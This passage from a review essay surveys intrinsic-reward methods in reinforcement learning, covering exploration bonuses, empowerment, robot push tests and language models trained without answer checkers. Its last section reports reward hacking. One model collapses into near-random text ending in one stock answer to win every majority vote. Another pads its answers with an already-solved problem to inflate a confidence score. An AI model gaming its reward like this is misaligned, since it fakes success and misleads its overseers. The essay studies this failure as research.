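The bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge, but the methods that did best in that game often did worse than ε-greedy in games where rewards are easy to find, even after tuning for those games. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) summarises the study as suggesting that none of the bonuses outperforms ε-greedy. That is fair for the games as a whole but too strong for the few with very sparse rewards. Taïga and colleagues also suspected that some of the published progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from better network designs introduced at the same time as the bonuses.

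Kayal and colleagues tested four intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only its surroundings and earns a reward only for completing the task. They compared these with a baseline of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, using the task reward alone. They trained every agent for 40 million frames and repeated each experiment five times.

The simplest bonus worked best. It equals 1/√*N* when the agent enters a state it has visited *N* times, so it is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. When the agent observed a compact code for each grid square, this bonus reached the highest return with the fewest frames in every environment. In the hardest one, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door in a large room, the agent succeeded with this bonus, while plain PPO struggled.

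Counting lost its advantage when the agent saw the same worlds as images. It requires the agent to recognise places it has visited, and there are too many images to count each one separately. A simple hashing scheme grouped the images but missed details that mattered, such as whether the agent was holding the key. The curiosity bonus, which had come second with compact codes, also failed in most of the image worlds. Rewarding the agent for varied actions worked slightly better because that bonus does not depend on recognising states.

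DIAYN had the worst results. Because its reward conflicts with the task reward, Kayal and colleagues used it alone for the first 25 million frames and gave the agent only the task reward for the remaining 15 million. DIAYN did worse than plain PPO in this comparison, which is one of the few to count pretraining toward the total number of frames. The researchers conclude that DIAYN does not promote exploration, but with compact observations, the fine-tuned DIAYN agents had seen more of the grid than any others in three of the four worlds. These agents tended to linger in corners and other places that were easy to tell apart, so it may be more accurate to say that they explored widely without learning what mattered for the task.

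The results also depend on the weight β, which the researchers either took from earlier work or tuned by searching. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no single weight is right everywhere, because curiosity is more useful in some states than in others. For example, a corridor that leads nowhere may be just as surprising as one that leads to the key. Their method trains a small network to set the weight for each state so that the weighted bonus correlates with the task reward that follows. In MiniGrid, agents trained this way learned faster and more steadily than agents given a curiosity bonus with a fixed weight.

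However, the method cannot help the agent find its first reward. Until then, the task reward after every state is zero, so the bonus has nothing to correlate with and the weights stay near their default. The improvement must come after the agent has succeeded at least once, when it needs to stop exploring the wrong corridor. The adjustment also relies entirely on the task reward, so the intrinsic reward becomes more useful only by depending more on the task.

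Empowerment can also serve as a bonus. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from recordings of earlier behaviour, which requires no new interaction provided that the recordings cover the relevant places. A high estimate marks a place worth exploring further, such as one with a key that opens a new room. Adding the estimate to training improved exploration on later goal-reaching tasks with sparse rewards.

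### Training on some levels and testing on others

An agent can also use exploration to cope with places it has never seen. Procgen is a collection of video games that generate new levels automatically. Experimenters often train an agent on 200 levels and test it on new ones without further learning. In the maze game, an agent trained with PPO on the task reward solves most of its training mazes but only a little over half of the new ones. In Heist, where it must collect keys in the right order, it solves about a quarter of the new levels.

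Ev Zisselman and colleagues argued in 2023 that exploring a maze is harder to memorise than solving it. An agent can solve 200 mazes by learning a route for each one, triggered by some recognisable detail. Visiting every part of those mazes would require memorising far longer routes, so a general habit such as following the walls is easier to learn. A policy trained only to explore should therefore lose less performance in a new maze.

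ExpGen trains one policy to explore, using a reward for visiting varied states, and several others to earn the task reward. In a new level, if enough of the task policies agree on an action, the agent takes it. If they disagree, the agent is probably somewhere unfamiliar, so it follows the exploring policy for a while and then checks again whether the task policies agree. ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels.

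This is among the clearest cases of an intrinsic objective improving on task reward alone. The improvement comes from combining the two, since the exploring policy has no information about where the cheese is. The method requires training several policies instead of the baseline's one. It suits games in which mistakes are reversible. An agent can walk back after a wrong turn in a maze, but exploring near a cliff could end the episode.

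The task policies can also agree and still be wrong. If all of them trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, they may all run past a coin placed elsewhere. Because they agree, ExpGen would not explore. It handles unfamiliar layouts better than goal misgeneralisation.

Explore-Go, by Max Weltevrede and colleagues, uses exploration only during training. Each episode begins with pure exploration for a random length of time, and the agent then starts the task from wherever it ended up. In a maze with one fixed entrance, an ordinary agent soon learns the best route and rarely sees the rest of the maze. With Explore-Go it has to solve the maze from many different positions, so the same 200 levels provide more varied practice. The researchers reported better performance on unseen levels in several environments. The intrinsic objective is used to generate training data, and the final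 policy pursues only the task.

The intrinsic reward that best prepares an agent for a new environment seems to depend on the environment. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, pretrained Dreamer agents on intrinsic rewards in four kinds of grid world, then tested them with a task reward in new worlds of the same kind. Some worlds contained hazards, and some had walls or obstacles that changed at random.

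Novelty and information gain did best in worlds where nothing was random. Empowerment did badly there because the agents settled in open areas away from walls and lava and saw little else. In the random worlds, empowerment did better than the other two. Agents seeking information became fixated on obstacles whose movements they could never learn to predict, while those seeking empowerment had to keep moving to retain any influence, and so saw more of the world. Rewarding both information gain and empowerment usually did at least as well as rewarding either alone.

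The study ranks intrinsic rewards against one another, so it does not show whether any of them beats training on the task. It also used a simplified measure of empowerment that assumed random actions instead of searching for the most informative ones. But the reversal makes it hard to defend any single intrinsic reward as generic preparation. To choose the better reward, a designer again needs some knowledge of what the agent will face, in this case whether the new environment will be random.

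The designer of ULEE, a more recent method, faces a similar choice in defining which features of a state count as a goal. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), the agent uses this definition to set its own goals during pretraining, then attempts new tasks in grid worlds with unfamiliar rules and objects. The paper acknowledges that the definition builds in a view of which behaviours are worth mastering and affects how hard it is to generalise to later tasks. For example, if goals are positions on the grid, the agent may become very good at reaching places but get no practice at combining two objects to make a third.

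## Tests under noise, pushes and interference

An agent that can navigate a new maze may still fall over when pushed. Shah and colleagues cite the study by Tiomkin, Salge and Polani to support the claim that intrinsic rewards protect against such disturbances. That study uses agents in small grid worlds. Other researchers have tested related ideas on simulated and real robots, in a few cases comparing them with agents trained to withstand disturbances.

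### Why fixed plans underestimate control

Suppose an agent has two turns with a coin on a table. On each turn it can flip the coin over or leave it alone, and between the turns a gust of wind tosses the coin at random. Open-loop empowerment is calculated only over sequences that the agent fixes in advance, such as "flip, then leave". Every such sequence ends with a random coin, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits. But an agent that looks at the coin after the gust can choose which side ends face up, so it has 1 bit of control that the open-loop calculation leaves out.

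Tiomkin, Salge and Polani call their remedy process empowerment. The agent imagines following policies that choose each action from everything it has done and observed so far, and its process empowerment is

*E*(*s*₀) = max *I*(final state; actions and observations on the way | *s*₀)

with the maximum over all such policies. Without randomness, the agent could work out every observation from its own actions, so the two measures agree. Under both measures the real agent looks at where it is before every move. Only the imagined moves differ.

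Because the formula counts the observations as well as the actions, the agent's process empowerment is still 1 bit if someone disconnects it from the coin, so that neither of its moves does anything. The side showing after the gust predicts the side showing at the end, although the agent influenced neither. Similarly, a television that shows a random picture and holds it for a while would look like something the agent controls. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani acknowledge that their measure includes the effects of noise in the environment. A purer version would count only the actions, but they have no algorithm for it yet.

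An extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes process empowerment. It keeps a separate policy for each imagined time step and updates these policies in turn. Feedback increases the amount of computation. An agent with four moves has 64 fixed sequences over three steps, but if each move can land it in any of four neighbouring cells, it has 4,096 possible histories of moves and positions.

### A bridge, a hallway and a racetrack

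In the first of the three grid worlds, Windy Bridge, a three-step bridge over water connects a narrow strip on the left to open ground on the right. The wind sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and falling into the water is fatal. The open ground offers more options, but open-loop empowerment dips in the middle of the bridge because many fixed action sequences end in the water. An agent that always moves towards higher open-loop empowerment therefore stays on the left. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge because policies can correct for the wind.

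Without noise, open-loop and process empowerment have the same average over the grid. Both fall as noise increases, and open-loop empowerment falls faster. Some of this gap comes from the definition, since process empowerment also counts what the agent merely observes. The different shapes of the two landscapes are better evidence that feedback matters, because they change which way the agent goes.

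Tiomkin, Salge and Polani use the other two worlds to test what they call empowerment cushioning. They start with a policy that solves an easy, undisturbed version of a task, then mix in moves that increase empowerment. At each step, noise moves the agent at random with probability α. Otherwise, the agent makes a move that increases empowerment with probability ζ and follows the old policy the rest of the time. With α at 0.2 and ζ at 0.5, 20% of its steps are random, 40% increase empowerment and 40% follow the old policy.

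In Hallway, the old policy heads straight for the right-hand end of an empty corridor. When the researchers add a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, the agent gets trapped a third of the time without noise. Mixing in either kind of empowerment, calculated with a horizon of three steps, steers it out of the trap, because a dead end leaves it few options. At a noise level of 0.2, open-loop empowerment no longer works, but process empowerment still guides the agent round the obstacle.

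In Race, the old policy drives the agent around a circular track, but in a few places it pushes the agent off the track, which is fatal. Process empowerment keeps the agent on a reasonable course even at a noise level of 0.25, where open-loop empowerment fails almost completely. Some plotted routes stop early at a point where no neighbouring state has higher empowerment.

Cushioning clearly helps here, and it helps more with feedback. But the results are plotted routes and average empowerment values, not the share of runs in which the agent reached the end of the corridor or completed a lap. High average empowerment shows only that the agent is doing well on the intrinsic objective.

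The comparison also leaves out a policy made for the disturbed problem, which would be easy to produce here. To calculate empowerment, the agent needs every transition probability, and these already include the obstacle, the noise and the faulty planner's pushes. With the same information and so few states, a designer could use dynamic programming to work backwards from the goal and find the route most likely to succeed. Cushioning would be more attractive if someone had a working controller but could not restate its goal to retrain it.

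Catenacci Volpi and Polani write in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* that an agent usually has to give up some reward to stay empowered. They calculate the most empowerment an agent can have while keeping its expected task score at or above a chosen minimum. Suppose four moves reliably lead to different places with expected scores of 10, 10, 8 and 0. With no minimum, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment at an average score of 7. If the average must be at least 9, it has 1.78 bits, and if it must be 10, it has 1 bit. Catenacci Volpi and Polani expect the sacrifice to be worthwhile when goals change often and without warning, but this does not establish that empowerment helps an agent with a fixed goal withstand a push.

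### Several ways to do one task

A task-optimised agent may learn only one solution, which makes it vulnerable when something blocks that solution. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address this with SMERL (structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning). It adds DIAYN's reward for distinguishable behaviours to the task reward, but only when the agent's total score is within ε of the best known score.

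If the shortest path through a forest scores 100 and a detour scores 92, an agent can earn extra reward for also learning the detour when ε is 10, but not when ε is 5. The same limit applies to the method's guarantee, which covers only changes after which the best policy is one that scored nearly as well in the original environment and still moves the agent in the same way. The guarantee covers a tree falling across the shortest path, but probably not a broken leg that forces a robot to crawl, because crawling would have scored badly in training.

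Kumar and colleagues trained three simulated bodies (a cheetah, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper) in undisturbed conditions. Each agent learned five different solutions, each with its own code. They then put an obstacle in the way, applied a force to a joint for a few steps, or switched off some of the motors. The agent tried each of its five solutions for one episode in the disturbed environment and kept the one that scored best.

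Having several policies helps because the best one can change under disturbance. Without disturbance, the cheetah's fifth policy scored best, at −72 (closer to zero is better), and its third scored worst, at −133. Under a force of 500 units, the third scored best, at −284, while the fifth scored −670. At 900 units all five failed, with scores from about −1,240 to −1,430.

SMERL matched or beat soft actor-critic, a standard learner that rewards random actions along with the task, in all nine combinations of body and disturbance. This held even when soft actor-critic also had five policies and the same five trials, so SMERL's benefit came from the diversity of its policies and not just from extra attempts. DIAYN alone solved the task only occasionally. Adding DIAYN's reward to the task reward was less consistent than SMERL, although it worked better for the walker with failed motors.

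One method compared with SMERL was robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains an agent against a second agent that pushes it. The resulting agent withstood forces and motor failures better than a single ordinary policy but did worse with obstacles. SMERL was more consistent across the tests. But RARL had only one policy and no trial episodes, so the comparison does not establish which kind of training is better. A fairer comparison would have given RARL five adversarially trained policies to choose from.

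The trials also limit where SMERL is useful. An agent that has to try five ways of walking after a motor fails may fall several times before it finds one that works. SMERL also needs the task reward twice, first to decide which solutions are good enough to diversify and then to choose among them, so diversity is a useful addition to the task reward here but not a replacement for it.

### Keeping an unstable world predictable

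Agents in *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), by Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), learn without a task reward. During each episode, the agent fits a probability distribution to the states it has seen so far, and its reward for a new state is the logarithm of that state's probability. The agent therefore comes to prefer familiar states, whereas a free-energy agent prefers observations that its designer specifies.

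In Tetris, for example, suppose the model treats each cell of the board separately and one cell has been full 5% of the time. The agent's reward for that cell is log₂ 0.95 = −0.07 bits if it is empty and log₂ 0.05 = −4.32 bits if it is full. An agent that has mostly seen an empty board therefore gets more reward by keeping it clear. After 3,000 rounds of training, this agent played almost perfectly and never lost, as did an agent trained with a penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty piled up increasingly varied patterns of blocks and got worse over time.

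Berseth and colleagues also put a simulated humanoid on a pedestal, pushed it with random forces and threw objects at it. The humanoid learned to stay on. In another test, it started out sliding towards a cliff and learned to brace itself against the ground. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off both the pedestal and the cliff.

The pedestal task tests resistance to pushes, but the agent trained under those pushes, so the result does not show that surprise minimisation prepares an agent for disturbances it has not encountered in training. The starting conditions probably matter too. A robot lying still on the floor is about as predictable as one standing still, so standing has an advantage partly because the robot starts each episode standing.

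Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, meaning that disruptive events happen whatever the agent does, so keeping things predictable takes skill. In a stable environment, the agent can minimise surprise by doing nothing, which is the dark-room problem. To tell the two apart, they compared how much the states varied under surprise-minimising, novelty-seeking and random behaviour. By this measure, Tetris and the Doom levels they used are unstable, but most Atari games are not, and they expect their method to do poorly on those games. A designer therefore has to know whether the environment is unstable before choosing between rewarding low surprise and rewarding novelty.

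Adding surprise minimisation to a reward for walking also helped the humanoid learn faster and fall less often. It learned faster still when the researchers initialised its distribution with eight recordings of walking, which in effect specified what should be familiar to the agent.

### Spreading out states instead of actions

Rewarding random actions is a common way to make an agent less brittle, and Eysenbach and Levine proved that it protects against some disturbances. But random actions may have little effect on where the agent goes. A cart with a strong forward motor and a very weak sideways one will barely explore to the side, however randomly it uses both.

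Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023), in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, therefore reward varied states. They keep the task reward and add

(α/2) log det *C*

where *C* describes how widely the agent's states spread out from its current position over a short time, and the determinant measures the volume of that spread. If the variance is 1 in each of two directions, the logarithm is zero and there is no bonus. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the total is the same but the bonus is −0.83α. The agent does better by spreading its movement evenly, so it has to work harder in the direction in which it has least control.

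The experiments compare the same planner with and without the bonus, which makes the comparison unusually clean. In a simple task of moving a point to a goal, both versions succeeded when the point moved equally easily in all directions. When sideways movement was a thousand times weaker, the version with the bonus still reached the goal, but the plain planner and soft actor-critic failed.

Berrueta and colleagues then trained a three-part simulated swimmer, once with a heavy tail and once with a tail a tenth as heavy, and swapped the tails without retraining. Both rival methods got worse after either swap. The agent with the bonus improved when its heavy tail was replaced with the light one. An agent trained with the light tail also swam better with the heavy tail than an agent trained with the heavy tail. The researchers attribute this to better exploration, because a body that is easier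 to control gives the agent more varied experience.

This is good evidence that an intrinsic bonus can help a task-trained agent cope with altered dynamics. But it covers only one change to one body, and none of the rivals had trained with a range of tail weights, the obvious engineered remedy. Raising the bonus's weight, α, from 1 to 100 improved the swimmer's task score, but above 100 the incentive to spread out outweighed the incentive to swim, and the score dropped. Berrueta and colleagues say this threshold is generally hard to predict.

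They also prove that their agents are "robust to random seeds", meaning that training eventually reaches the same quality of behaviour from any starting point, provided that some algorithm can reliably learn the objective. This is different from withstanding pushes. The proof requires that the agent can always get back to where it was, and a simulated four-legged robot that can flip onto its back breaks this condition. In ordinary training with resets, the bonus gave that robot no advantage over the plain planner. When the robot had to learn in a single attempt without resets, the version with the bonus still did better than its rivals, but its results varied more than the swimmer's. The guarantee would be most useful for legged robots that might be pushed, but it is weakest there because the usual danger is a fall.

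### Training with the disturbances

Engineers who want a robot to withstand pushes usually push it during training. In domain randomisation, a simulator varies the robot's weight, the friction of the floor, the sensor noise and other conditions from one episode to the next, and the agent learns a policy with a high average task score:

max over π of E[*J*(π, ξ)]

where ξ is the set of conditions and *J* the expected task score under them. In adversarial training, an opponent looks for the conditions that hurt the agent most, and the agent learns to do as well as possible against them:

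max over π of min over ξ of *J*(π, ξ)

Randomisation and adversarial training can favour different behaviour. Suppose a fast gait scores 100 without a push and 0 with one, while a cautious gait scores 80 and 70. If pushes occur in 10% of episodes, the fast gait averages 90 and the cautious one 79, so randomisation produces the fast gait. If pushes occur in half of the episodes, the averages are 50 and 75, so randomisation produces the cautious gait. With an adversary that can always push, the cautious gait scores better, 70 against 0, however rare pushes are in reality.

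Kumar and colleagues object that randomisation requires someone to specify every kind of variation in advance, and that adversarial training can be unstable and too pessimistic. Both criticisms are fair, but the methods have worked very well on physical robots. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot trained in simulation completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people. In 2024, Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues described a full-sized humanoid that trained in randomised simulations and could then walk outdoors and withstand external disturbances without further training. Both robots learned from engineered rewards, so such rewards do not in themselves make behaviour brittle.

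Fan Shi and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries to attack learned controllers for four-legged robots and found sequences of fairly small disturbances that made even strong controllers fail. Further training against those attacks made the controllers more robust. With this method, the designer must decide what the adversary is allowed to do but doesn't have to think of every dangerous disturbance.

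### Pushing a real humanoid

The most impressive push tests of an agent trained largely without task rewards come from Li, Luo and colleagues' *BFM-Zero* (2025). They trained a controller in simulation and installed it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. While the robot held a pose with its arms stretched out, people kicked it in the leg, shoved it and dragged it to the ground. After one hard shove, it drew in its arms, took several quick running steps, slowed down and spread its arms again. When someone pulled it over, it got up and returned to the pose.

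Like Meta Motivo, on whose method it builds, the controller has a policy for each code *z*. One network, *F*, predicts where each policy will lead, and another, *B*, turns any state into a list of numbers. To perform a new task, the system averages *B*(*s*) over stored states, weighting each by the task reward *r*(*s*) it would earn:

*z* = average of *r*(*s*) *B*(*s*)

The robot then follows the policy with that code. For a target pose, the code is *B* applied to that pose. A user can supply task rewards like this one after training, but the networks otherwise learn from how states follow one another.

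But Li and colleagues also rewarded the policies for resembling 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, and penalised the robot for straining its joints, letting its feet slip and making jerky movements. They varied its mass, its centre of gravity and the friction of the floor, added sensor noise, and gave it random pushes that could change its speed by up to half a metre per second. Some training episodes began with the robot in a falling position. The robot had therefore already practised much of what it had to do in the push tests.

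No experiment removes these ingredients one at a time and then pushes the robot, so nobody can say how much each contributes to its recovery. Some of the other evidence does help to separate them:

- **Motion data.** The paper that introduced Meta Motivo, *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), explains that exploration without a task seldom yields useful experience when a body has many joints and falls over easily. Its version with human recordings outperformed task-free learning without them.
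- **Randomisation and penalties.** According to Li and colleagues, these make little difference to scores in simulation but are essential on the physical robot. Without the penalties, it became highly unstable.
- **Task-free learning.** This allows one controller to hold any pose or pursue any reward it can represent, and to keep doing so from wherever a push leaves it. That is a benefit for reuse, but it does not show that a controller trained only to hold the pose, with the same recordings and pushes, would recover any less well.

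Li and colleagues attribute the natural recovery less to practice with disturbances than to their learning algorithm, the reward for human-like movement and the penalties. This is plausible, since a robot that has learned to move like a person can use the steps and ways of getting up it has learned. If they are right, much of the recovery would come from parts of the system that contain a good deal of human guidance. The push tests lack measured forces and success rates, so they cannot settle the question.

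With 4 kilograms attached to its torso, the robot lost its balance within five seconds when it tried to stand on one leg. The researchers then searched for a better code using a reward for keeping the right foot more than 15 centimetres off the ground, and with the new code the robot stood for over 15 seconds. The networks did not need retraining, but somebody had to write a task reward to correct for the extra weight.

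*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a successor, extended the approach to handling boxes and provides the missing numbers, at least in simulation. While the simulated robot was halfway through carrying a box, either the box was knocked down or a downward force of 2,000 newtons on the robot's pelvis, about the weight of 200 kilograms, knocked the robot over. The table gives the share of 300 attempts in which the box still ended up within 20 centimetres of its target.

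| Controller | Undisturbed | Box knocked down | Robot knocked over |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BFM | 94.3% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| OmniContact, which plans movements and then tracks them | 92.7% | 60.0% | 1.3% |
| PhysHSI, trained with task rewards and motion data | 37.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| LessMimic, which represents the geometry of contact | 26.0% | 7.0% | 2.7% |

The last two rivals were already struggling without a disturbance, so their scores after a fall are weak evidence about robustness. The comparison with OmniContact is more informative because it and I-BFM performed almost equally well without a disturbance. OmniContact's planner depends on the robot being able to return to the planned movement, which is often impossible from the floor, whereas I-BFM can get up and continue towards the target. I-BFM had no clear advantage when the task was to push a box along the ground and something knocked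 the box aside. It succeeded in 46% of attempts and OmniContact in 40%, a gap smaller than the variation between OmniContact's test runs.

I-BFM also uses human motion recordings and auxiliary rewards in training. For the test, people wrote separate task rewards for phases such as grasping, carrying, lowering and releasing the box. Its success also depends heavily on details unrelated to the choice between intrinsic and engineered rewards. When Han and colleagues removed a component that gives the policy information about both its next step and its longer-term target, the success rate for carrying without disturbances fell from 94.3% to 51.0%.

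A better test of whether task-free learning itself protects the robot would be to train a second policy on a reward for carrying the box, using the same network, recordings and randomised physics, with plenty of practice at getting up. If that policy also recovered from nine falls in ten, the training conditions would explain the recoveries.

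## Language models trained on their own internal signals

Robot experiments rarely vary the reward alone. This is easier with language models, because researchers can keep the model, problems and learning algorithm the same and replace the program that checks the answers with a signal computed from the model's own outputs. Models trained on such a signal often improve as fast as models trained with the checking program, but most get worse if training continues.

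### Replacing the checker

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. In the usual training for mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a checker gives 1 to every answer that matches the known solution and 0 to the rest. A common algorithm called GRPO then computes

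advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage likelier and the others less likely. If three of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A further penalty, weighted by a number β, discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point.

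Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the checker's mark with self-certainty, the average over all tokens in the answer of

*D*(*U* ‖ *p*)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *p* the model's prediction for the next token and *U* the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a prediction of 25% for each earns 0 bits. A prediction of 70% for one token and 10% for each of the others earns 0.62 bits, and 97% with 1% for each of the others earns 2.99. The formula ignores whether the answer is right. Zhao and colleagues expected it to help because models tend to be less confident about problems they cannot solve. Self-certainty is close to the opposite of a curiosity reward, and among the objectives tested on robots and games it most resembles surprise minimisation.

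The other common signal is agreement. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers to each problem, treats the most frequent one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every sample that matches it. Suppose the right answer is 12 and five of eight samples agree. If they agree on 12, the rewards are exactly what a checker would give. If they agree on 10, and the other three samples are one 12 and two 15s, each 10 gets an advantage of +0.77 and the 12 gets −1.29, so training makes the right answer rarer.

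A wrong majority vote can still produce mostly correct rewards if the wrong answers differ from one another. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the majority answer of one 7-billion-parameter model was right only 37% of the time at the start of training, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Most samples gave wrong answers that differed from the majority answer, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

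Even with 92% of rewards correct, training can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose two of eight samples give the wrong answer 10 and the other six give six different wrong answers. Six of the eight rewards are correct, but training makes only 10 more likely. A checker would have given all eight samples 0 and left the model unchanged.

### Gains on mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on 7,500 mathematics problems, once with a checker and once with self-certainty. They tested the models on other mathematics problems (MATH500) and on programming (LiveCodeBench), which the training did not cover. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

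| Parameters | MATH500: untrained | Checker | Self-certainty | LiveCodeBench: untrained | Checker | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| 3 billion | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| 7 billion | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| 14 billion | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 |

Self-certainty nearly matched the checker in mathematics, even though it contains no information about the right answers. The evidence that it transfers better to code is weaker. The two smaller models wrote better programs after training on self-certainty than on the checker's reward, but the larger ones did about equally well with either. The 3-billion-parameter model's 15.3% was the best result from four settings of the penalty weight β. With no penalty, it scored 8.1%, worse than before training. On a different test, predicting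 a program's output, the two larger models scored about four percentage points higher with self-certainty.

The method also worked outside the Qwen family. It raised a Llama model's score on mathematics from 43.6% to 47.6% and an OLMo model's from 30.2% to 37.2%. Training with the checker instead gave scores of 49.4% and 37.4%, respectively.

Majority voting produced larger gains, but Zuo and colleagues trained the models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. Its MATH500 gain was almost as large as that of a copy trained on the true answers to the same questions. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. On another competition set, a smaller model's average score after training was more than 20 points higher than the score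 of its original majority vote, so it had learned to do more than reproduce its early votes.

### What the early gains consist of

Much of the early improvement seems to come from learning to finish an answer and put it in the required format. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on self-certainty and examined its answers to about 500 problems. Before training, 291 answers were correct, but only 260 of those were in the required format. After 20 updates, 289 were correct, and 288 of those were in the required format. The score rose from 52.4% to 58.3%, although the model solved no more problems than before.

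Zuo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Before training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones probably often fails to end its answers in time, and a reward for agreement helps because an unfinished answer cannot match the majority.

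Zhang and colleagues describe how this benefit becomes a drawback as training continues. Before training with a related reward for low entropy, one model found the correct remainder of a polynomial division but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 updates, it answered correctly and stopped. After 80, it made an algebra mistake and stopped without checking. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction, also became rarer as training on self-certainty went on.

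The outcome depends heavily on the starting model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell to 45.4% after 80 updates, well below its starting score. A version already trained to follow instructions only got worse, falling from 63.6% to 49.6%. A model specialised in mathematics was still improving after 80 updates.

Zhao and colleagues used the same 3-billion-parameter model, the same problems and the same β, and their model kept its gains through two passes over the data. Neither paper explains the difference. Self-certainty may be very sensitive to details of the set-up, which would make it hard to use without a checker to monitor the results.

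### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training for longer. On two sets of problems, it worked as well as training on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, the model improved for 400 to 600 updates and then failed abruptly, while a copy trained on true answers kept improving. The failing model responded to every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer.

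The model had hacked a reward that contained no task-specific formula. Its behaviour is optimal under that reward, because if the model always answers "1", every vote is unanimous and every sample earns a reward of 1.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

- stopping early, when accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers begins to fall
- taking the votes once, from the original model, and keeping those labels fixed
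- training only on the easiest third of the problems, which the researchers could pick out by how strongly the samples agreed.

Early stopping is reliable but reintroduces a checker, though only for 1% of the problems. Fixed labels work because a model that gives every problem the same answer no longer matches them. A fixed model that scores confidence can still be exploited. When Zhao and colleagues scored self-certainty with the original model instead of the one in training, the trained model learned to raise its score by appending a second problem that it had already solved. It could do this because a fixed scoring formula, unlike a fixed label, rewards any text that scores well.

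The damage also depends on the reward signal. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model that collapses when trained with majority voting performs about as well as before on code and general knowledge, because it has mainly learned to put a stock answer in the answer box. Self-certainty and low-entropy rewards concentrate the model's predictions on a few tokens, which affects everything it writes.

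### Do these methods scale?

Recent work suggests that internal signals do not replace task-specific rewards, at least in their simple forms. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that majority voting drives the model towards certainty in whichever answer was most popular at the start, whether or not that answer is right. If the model fully optimised the reward in each round, the odds of the majority answer would be multiplied by e^(1/β) per round. With β = 1, an answer with five votes in eight would go from 63% of samples to 82%, 92% and then 97% over three rounds.

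The proof assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. It therefore explains why a model becomes confident in its initial majority answers, but not why it later gives every problem the same answer, because by then the majority answers have changed.

He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with five internal rewards, and under all five its accuracy rose and then fell. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, but even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same collapse for other models and subjects. The only exception was a mathematics-specialised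 model trained on mathematics with majority voting, and the same model collapsed after about 200 updates when trained with self-certainty.

Collapse is less likely when the model trains on a small set of problems. Over 600 updates, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Once the model's sampled answers agree on every problem in a small set, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. Training on 32 problems where almost all the majority answers were wrong still improved scores on other competition problems. The model did not improve by learning the solutions to those 32, which again suggests that training mainly makes existing abilities easier to use.

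Part of this criticism applies to checkers too. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that training with a checker made right answers more frequent but reduced the range of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts. Unlike a model's internal signals, though, a checker makes only right answers more frequent, so longer training does not entrench popular mistakes.

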